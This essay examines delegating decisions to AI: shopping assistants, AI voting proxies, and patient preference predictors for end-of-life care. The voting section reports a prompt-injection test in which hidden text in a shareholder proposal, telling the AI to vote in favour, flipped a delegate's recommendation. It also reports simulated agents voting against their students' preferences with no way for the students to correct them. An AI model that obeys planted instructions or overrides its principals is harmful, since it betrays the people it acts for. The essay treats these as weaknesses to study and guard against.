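The narrowing grew when agents picked items one at a time instead of all together, and when they worked from a participant's own picks in the same catalogue instead of a general summary. Yet agents with those picks were better at telling which people had unusual or varied tastes. So an assistant can learn that Ana is more adventurous than most people and still choose too cautiously for her.

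Suppose Ana orders risotto on six evenings in ten and lamb on the other four, with no pattern that her assistant can detect. If its developers reward only accuracy, the assistant will always order risotto and never lamb, because that is right 60% of the time. Ordering the two dishes in her own proportions would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

People can counteract this by making their instructions more personal. *Agentic Interactions* reports an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf. The results varied, if anything, more than when people bargained for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. This is evidence against the idea that delegation always makes people more alike, though it may also mean that people who write poor instructions get worse deals.

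### A profile that learns from itself

The problem gets worse if the assistant learns from its own orders. Suppose Ana's record starts with ten dinners she chose herself, six of them risotto and four lamb. The assistant then orders risotto for the next 90 evenings and adds each order to the record. Her profile now shows 96 risottos in 100 dinners, though her tastes haven't changed. If they had shifted towards lamb in the second month, the record wouldn't show it. This differs from recommendation software making people fonder of what it shows them, because here only the profile changes.

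Ordering in proportion to the record doesn't solve this. If the chance of lamb each evening equals its share of the record so far, a random run of risotto in the first few weeks lowers that share and makes lamb less likely from then on. This is a Pólya urn process. Starting from six risottos and four lambs, the share of risotto has about a one in three chance of eventually settling below 45% or above 75%, and the assistant will treat the final share as Ana's taste.

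The developers could train the assistant only on dinners that Ana orders herself, but those get older every month. *Affording Choice*, The New Rambler's review of Sunstein's book on the subject, reports his concession that people should probably choose actively where they benefit from variety, because defaults based on past choices give them more of the same. The review suggests that a default could include a diversity quota. With a quota, the assistant would order Ana lamb four evenings in ten, but if it couldn't predict which four, it would order the wrong dinner 48% of the time. If she orders for herself once or twice a week, she gets some variety and the assistant gets fresh evidence, though she has to do some of the work she wanted to avoid.

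### Delegates that vote

Unlike a parcel, which Ana can send back, a vote can't be changed once the count is over. Even so, several people have proposed delegating votes to software. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed personal models that would vote on behalf of members of online organisations and consult them only when a prediction was uncertain. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a similar system for whole countries, in which each citizen would have an AI delegate that voted on every proposed law. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the delegate and when to step in.

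In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes building a delegate for shareholder votes. He worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run, then gave the delegate a deliberately difficult proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall himself would have given. Hall then added a message to the proposal in characters invisible to human readers. The message claimed that major investors and advisers supported the proposal and told the AI to vote in favour, and the delegate changed its recommendation to yes.

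Hall says that current models often detect this trick, and that it might be too risky to try on a real proposal. But he also found a visible method that worked. He had another model imitate ISS, one of two firms that dominate shareholder advising, and with the right instructions it agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals. When he added a section to one proposal describing it as a priority for institutional investors, the model's answer flipped. A delegate that consults the user only when unsure is still vulnerable to such attacks if the added text leaves it confident in the wrong answer.

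In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe a class in which thirty Stanford students trained agents to vote for them. The students first voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing why the teachers wanted their answers. Each then talked to an agent about their principles, and the agent voted on the same proposals. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

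Two agents matched all ten votes. One student had asked her agent for the questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other had told his agent to challenge his answers. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents would be under 3%, so these methods may have helped. But Hall and his colleagues singled out the methods after seeing the scores, and they say the methods need repeated tests.

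The students' agents then entered a simulated legislature, where they could buy and sell votes for tokens. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the others, and the student thought he would have wanted this. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. To bargain for someone, an agent has to know how much she cares about each issue and what she would never trade away, which a list of yes and no answers doesn't include. Once the simulation began, the students could watch their agents but couldn't correct or veto them, so they had lost much of what makes delegation safe.

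### Is a vote a report?

Better models would fix some of these failures, but whether they could then replace Ana's vote depends on what a vote is for. On one view, citizens vote to report what they want, and an election adds up the reports. Many citizens never vote. In their AI Frontiers essay on political proxies, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that less affluent groups often participate less, and they argue that equal access to proxies could give everyone a more equal say. A proxy could also vote in minor contests, where most voters Hall knows guess or leave the line blank.

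On this view, even a mediocre proxy could improve the result. Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 want a new bus line and 400 don't. If 40% of the supporters vote and 70% of the opponents do, the bus line loses, 240 votes to 280. If everyone instead had a proxy that was right only 62% of the time, like the students' agents, and the errors were random, the bus line would get 524 of the 1,000 votes on average and win more than nine such elections in ten.

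But the errors might not be random. Suppose a misleading sentence in the proposal makes the proxies of 120 supporters vote no, and every other proxy votes correctly. The proxies are now 88% accurate, but the bus line loses 480 to 520. Many random errors are less likely to change the result than a few that all go the same way. Hall worries that about three systems could end up casting most shareholders' votes, which would make shared errors more likely and give campaigners a strong reason to tailor their writing to those systems.

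On the other view, voting is part of governing together. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill compared a vote to a juror's verdict, which should express a judgement about the case, not the juror's personal wishes. If a juror sent a perfect model of herself to court, it might return the verdict she would have reached, but the defendant could still complain that she hadn't considered the evidence. Ana's vote for mayor helps decide who governs her neighbours, and they never authorised her assistant. Her permission is enough for the assistant to order her dinner, but on this view she owes it to her neighbours to think about the vote herself.

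Elected representatives already decide most things for citizens, as defenders of proxies can point out, but they are supposed to consider each bill. *Training AI to Govern for Us* quotes Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his industry. Constituents can also question their representative and vote him out. A preference model only predicts what Ana would say about the bill, and if she has never thought about it, there may be nothing to predict. The Stanford class often ran into this problem. Sometimes Claude stated a principle that felt right to people once they read it, and at other times they felt they were letting Claude do their thinking.

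Schneier and Sanders share this concern. They argue that political preferences come from education, discussion and debate, and that people who leave the debate to their proxies could lose any sense of personal conviction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a public platform that tries to keep people involved. AI agents deliberate for people, who can change what their agents say as their own views develop. Ana can learn from the debate if she comes back to read it.

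The two views disagree most clearly about contests that voters leave blank. A proxy that fills in Ana's vote for an obscure judge doesn't replace any thinking, because she would have skipped that contest without considering it. If votes are reports of opinion, the proxy lets hers count. But if voting is a way of governing together, leaving the line blank was a reasonable choice because it left the decision to people who had thought about the judges, and the proxy's guess makes their votes count for less.

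Each view fits only some votes. If a town asks its residents which evening the library should stay open, it wants to know what suits them, and a proxy can answer well for Ana. If it asks whether to close the library for good, residents who never use it have to consider those who do. A record of the books Ana borrows is then a poor substitute for her judgement, though an assistant could improve that judgement by giving her both sides' arguments.

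### Who answers for the delegate?

Ana gave the assistant permission to buy coffee, so if it buys the wrong coffee while following her instructions, she owes the shop the money, just as she would if she had sent a friend. She may still have a complaint against the developers.

Accepting the consequences of a decision is easier than explaining it. If a neighbour asks Ana why she voted against the bus line, she can say why she trusted her proxy and perhaps show him its reasoning. But she can't offer that reasoning as her own if she never considered the question. Lavi identifies a related risk, that people who give opinions without responsibility for the consequences may become capricious. Lavi proposes a constitution that puts some decisions beyond ordinary votes. This could prevent the worst laws, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to think harder about issues like the bus line.

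Responsibility is harder to assign when something goes wrong. Suppose hidden text in a ballot measure changes the votes of 10,000 proxies. Whoever planted the text is most to blame, but the developers share the blame if they knew of the weakness and did nothing. Investigators would also have to work out which system failed. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law has to establish which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable, and that what looks like a single agent is often several instances running on different models. Ana's proxy might use one company's model to store her profile, another's to read the ballot measure and a third's to fill in her vote.

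Ana's share of the blame depends on how much control she kept. If she knew that hidden text could fool her proxy and had time to check its vote but didn't, her neighbours can fairly blame her for the result. If she couldn't inspect or stop the vote, they can't fairly blame her for it, but they can ask why she gave her ballot to a proxy she couldn't stop.

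## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Ana chose to give her ballot to a proxy, but an unconscious patient can neither hand over a decision nor take it back. Suppose Ana's mother has a major stroke and falls into a coma, having left no instructions. Her doctors need to decide whether, if her heart stops, they should let her die or attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard on her chest and often giving electric shocks. If they acted on a model's prediction, they would not be pre-empting any choice of hers, just as with the unconscious patient who needed a transfusion.

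### What substituted judgement asks

In such cases doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a relative, who decides for the patient. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. If nobody can tell what the patient would have chosen, the surrogate falls back on the patient's best interests. But Earp and colleagues point out that medical knowledge is often not enough to determine what those are. Patients differ, for example, in whether they would accept any disability for another year with their grandchildren. So the doctors need to know what Ana's mother cares about even if their only aim is to do her good.

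"As the patient would have decided" can mean two things. In a comment that Earp and colleagues discuss, Schwan asks whether a predictor should forecast the choice a patient would actually make or find the treatment that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second, and like Enoch they would treat an unconscious patient whose only objection had been a fear of needles. But researchers test predictors against what people say they would choose, so a predictor that corrected for fear would score lower whenever someone's answer reflected that fear.

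### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published the standard review of surrogates' accuracy in 2006. Researchers can't ask patients in a coma what they want, so they present imaginary scenarios to people who can still answer and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment the patient needed to stay alive. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

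Close relatives predict a patient's preferences with 68% accuracy on average, but results vary widely. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes 68% as a level that relatives rarely exceed, yet in the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

As with the survey predictions, a percentage also means little without a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs considered four imaginary strokes. In one scenario, the patient could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about any of them could have guessed "yes" every time and been right in 97.5% of cases. Statisticians correct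 for this kind of agreement with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. They actually agreed in 96%. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. It was no higher in the other three scenarios. Patients who want something unusual have the most need of a relative who knows them, but surrogates identified only one of the five who refused the drug.

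Families might predict a patient's wishes better if they discussed them in advance, but the evidence is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier conversations made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know what the patient wanted, but not significantly more accurate. If so, talking mainly makes people more willing to guess. However, the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

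### From surveys to a personal model

In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor based on large surveys. Researchers would ask thousands of people what treatment they would want in various situations and record their age, sex and other characteristics. Software would then use patterns in the data to predict what a particular patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that such a predictor could be as accurate as patients' relatives at predicting their wishes, even with only basic demographic data.

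Ten years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model further on the patient's own material, such as emails, health records and earlier treatment decisions. They call the resulting model the P4. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race for Px", in which developers use more and more personal data, hoping to predict preferences more accurately.

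Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, report the first proof of concept that uses machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with accuracy up to 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more useful than the accuracy figure, because the models and the partners answered the same question about the same people. The 70.6% depends partly on how many people wanted CPR, just as the surrogates' 96%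 depended on how many wanted the drug.

People's answers about CPR may also rest on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who studied older adults in the same Swiss survey, note that people often know little about how many patients survive it. If they ask for CPR because they overestimate its chances, a model can predict their answers perfectly and still recommend CPR they wouldn't want if they knew the odds.

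Researchers have also run early tests of language models. According to *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70% of choices between treatments after seeing a limited sample of earlier answers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development in Singapore that gives its user scenarios, learns how her priorities shift between them, and shows which of her values support each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time.

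Such a score is weaker evidence when fewer people took part. Suppose researchers test a system on 12 people who answer five questions each, and it predicts 48 of the 60 answers correctly, or 80%. This would be encouraging, but it would show little more than that the approach is worth testing further. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 88%, so the system's true accuracy might be no better than the 68% for relatives. The real uncertainty is larger because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A small sample can also miss whole groups of patients. If the system always failed for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, there would be a 28% chance that the 12 participants included nobody from that group.

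Larger studies would still have to rely mostly on imaginary cases. If a patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the decision was right. Earp and colleagues note that if a patient recovers, her illness may have changed her, so she may answer differently than she would have before it. They recommend comparing relatives and predictors on the same scenarios and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity.

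As of February 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the system they propose. They want hospitals to start with small, controlled studies in which the system only supports human decisions, with explicit consent for each type of data. NUS Medicine also presents its work as a proof of concept, not a service for patients.

### Ana and the model disagree

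Suppose the hospital has a P4 trained on Ana's mother's messages, and it predicts that she would refuse CPR. Ana is sure her mother would want it. If relatives are right 68% of the time and the model is right 70.6% of the time, the doctors may be tempted to follow the model.

But these figures are of little help when the model and Ana disagree, because exactly one of them is then right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model is right and Ana wrong in 22.6% of all cases (0.706 × 0.32), while Ana is right and the model wrong in 20.0% (0.68 × 0.294). The model is therefore right in only 53% of their disagreements. The table shows this percentage for other levels of model accuracy, with Ana's accuracy held at 68%.

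| Model's overall accuracy | How often they disagree | Model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 44% | 50% |
| 70.6% | 43% | 53% |
| 80% | 39% | 65% |
| 90% | 36% | 81% |

The two mistakes also have different consequences. If the doctors wrongly withhold CPR, Ana's mother dies although she wanted to live. If they wrongly attempt it, she may survive in a condition she dreaded, but the doctors can still stop other treatment if they later learn more about her wishes. This difference seems a good reason to attempt CPR when the prediction is little better than a coin toss. It would be a weaker reason if the model were right in four disagreements out of five.

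Earp and colleagues think a disagreement can be useful in itself. Ana would have to explain why she thinks her mother would want CPR, and might realise that she is speaking from her own fear of losing her. They admit this could also be stressful. Under their proposal, families could normally decline to hear the prediction, and people would remain responsible for the decision. Some critics doubt this is enough, because a precise answer from a machine may be hard to resist at such a moment. An anonymous reviewer of the proposal also worried that relatives would feel obliged to use the system even though it was optional.

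Ana may object that the decision is hers. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, while the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. So a prediction can replace a relative's choice even when it doesn't replace the patient's. However, Ana has less reason to complain than she had about her own job. Under substituted judgement, her task is to find out what her mother would want, and she has no claim to have her own wishes followed instead.

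### Other people's preferences as evidence

Suppose the hospital has only a population predictor. Seventy-five percent of women of Ana's mother's age and background say they would refuse CPR after such a stroke, so the predictor's output is that she would refuse it too. Ana objects that this treats her mother as a statistic.

The philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John have raised objections of this kind. In 2018 Sharadin compared such predictions with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. In a standard example, three quarters of the people at a concert got in without paying. Few of us would hold one audience member liable on that figure alone, even though it makes it 75% likely that he didn't pay. Similarly, critics say, doctors who respect Ana's mother must base their decision on her own values. Her age may help predict her decision, but it wouldn't have been her reason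 for it.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied in 2022 that objections like these don't justify rejecting a predictor. A defender can agree that her age wouldn't have been her reason and say that the doctors use it only to find out what she would have wanted. Relatives also rely on clues that weren't the patient's reasons, such as how quiet she became when someone mentioned a hospital. The comparison with a court is also imperfect, because a court can dismiss a claim if the evidence is of the wrong kind, while the doctors have to either attempt CPR or not. Ignoring the statistics might only make them more likely to get it wrong. The interview study also mentions earlier research in which patients strongly supported predictors. That support makes it harder to reject predictors on patients' behalf, though it doesn't prove that predictors respect them.

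The objection is stronger when the data reflect unfair treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. Suppose a woman would ask for CPR mainly because she fears that doctors give up too easily on patients like her. A model could predict her request correctly without showing what she would want from doctors she trusted. Some surrogates in the interviews similarly feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

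### Autonomy without a decision

A personal model was meant to answer the complaint about other people's data, since it draws on what Ana's mother wrote herself. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that it still can't respect the mother's autonomy, because she can no longer decide anything. He adds that respecting autonomy involves more than giving people the right treatment. He fears that if doctors could respect a patient's autonomy just by following her values, a doctor might secretly give a placebo to a patient who is able to decide, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it.

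Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo would be wrong because it undermines a choice the patient can make now. When she can't make one, doctors can still respect the autonomy she used to have. They should follow her advance directive (a document stating her wishes about future treatment) or, if she has none, the values she held when she could decide. Earp and colleagues add that doctors treat unconscious people in emergencies and renew prescriptions without new, explicit consent, and that bioethicists don't generally think this violates anyone's autonomy.

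Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, reports Annoni's further reply that identifying a patient's preferences is not enough, because the patient must have expressed them in a specific act of self-determination, such as writing an advance directive. If Ana's mother only complained in an email about how much she hated hospitals, she expressed an attitude but gave no instruction. Annoni seems right about this, because the doctors can't say that she refused CPR, however accurately the model predicts her preferences.

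But Earp and colleagues don't need her to have refused it. They can say that treatment should fit what she cared about, which in Enoch's terms is non-alienation, not sovereignty. Much of the disagreement is then about which of these deserves to be called autonomy. Summarising his argument in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni accepts that a P4 could be worth developing because it might honour a patient's unique identity and reduce the burden on surrogates. But it could reduce that burden without honouring the patient. If a P4 gave confident predictions, Ana might be relieved to let it decide, even if the predictions were no more accurate than a coin toss, but that would not honour her mother.

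Daus has brought integrity and the way people face death into the debate. One version of this concern is that Ana's mother's old messages can show only how she thought about death while it was far away. She might have reached a different view as it approached, and no record made in good health could contain that. In her case, though, the stroke, not the model, took away her chance to do this. The concern is more serious for a dying patient who can still talk. Her family might consult the model to spare her a painful conversation, and so deprive her of a chance to work out how she wants to die.

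### Finding what she said

Marchegiani would have the hospital search Ana's mother's messages instead of predicting her decision. If any bear on CPR, her family and doctors should read those messages themselves. If none do, a P4 will rely on patterns from other people, and its answer may wrongly appear to reflect her own views. The complaint about population data would then apply to the P4 too, though this would be harder to notice.

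She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. The software breaks a patient's messages into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It also converts two sentences, one saying that the patient wants the treatment and the other saying that the patient doesn't. It then finds the passages closest to each sentence and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

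Context matters because people say different things to different listeners. In one of Marchegiani's examples, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people. She has recently told a close friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the church's view to her family because she fears their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to follow the church's view simply because it appears more often.

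Something similar could explain the disagreement between Ana and the model. Suppose her mother always told Ana that she would fight to the end, but wrote to a friend last spring that she didn't want to die attached to a machine, as her own father had. If the retriever shows Ana this message, which she has never seen, she may change her mind, or she may point out that her mother wrote it on the anniversary of her father's death and often said such things when she was sad. Either way, Ana can discuss the evidence with the doctors, which she couldn't do if she had only the model's prediction.

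Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said she would never want to live in a certain condition. But Marchegiani says that no reliable method can yet trace a P4's answer to a particular message in its training data. So someone would have to find the email and check it, which is what the retriever already does.

Her argument overlooks one way a prediction might add something. Suppose Ana's mother made ten unrelated remarks about independence, illness and her garden, each 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse CPR as from someone who would want it. No single remark would be worth quoting to the doctors, but together they multiply the odds of refusal by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which would raise a 50% chance of refusal to 86%. A model might pick up such a pattern where a family reading the messages one by one would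 not. Marchegiani could answer that these clues matter only because of what other people who talk like this tend to want. She accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an open question, but thinks a P4 would need to be significantly more accurate than the retriever to make up for being less transparent.

The retriever could also expose private information. A search for views on CPR might show Ana that her mother had an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. That would keep her mother's secrets from Ana, but not from the person reading the results.

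### When the patient can answer

Suppose Ana's mother wakes after three days, weak but able to understand her situation. The doctors then have to ask her, however confident the prediction is. Even Earp and colleagues, who designed the P4, say that a predictor should not override people who can still decide for themselves. They support using it because a patient in a coma can't be consulted. That reason doesn't justify an assistant accepting a job for Ana when she is at home and can answer the phone.

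Some patients fall between these cases. Ana's mother might be too confused to follow an explanation of CPR but still shake her head whenever a doctor mentions it. Earp and colleagues think doctors should ask about such a patient's present attitudes, because they may be clues to what she wanted before and may also matter in their own right. A model trained on her earlier life can help doctors work out what she wanted before, but it can't determine how much weight her present reaction should have.

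Ana's mother could have used the model herself before her stroke. Ballantyne and Style, as Earp and colleagues report, suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve. Critics such as Mertes would rather put the effort into ordinary directives, which record a patient's wishes without a prediction. But decades of campaigns have had limited success in getting people to write them, and a review that Earp and colleagues cite found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. A draft might at least make it easier to start. If Ana's mother had read in a draft that she would refuse CPR, crossed that out and signed the page, her doctors could have followed her decision instead of the model's prediction.
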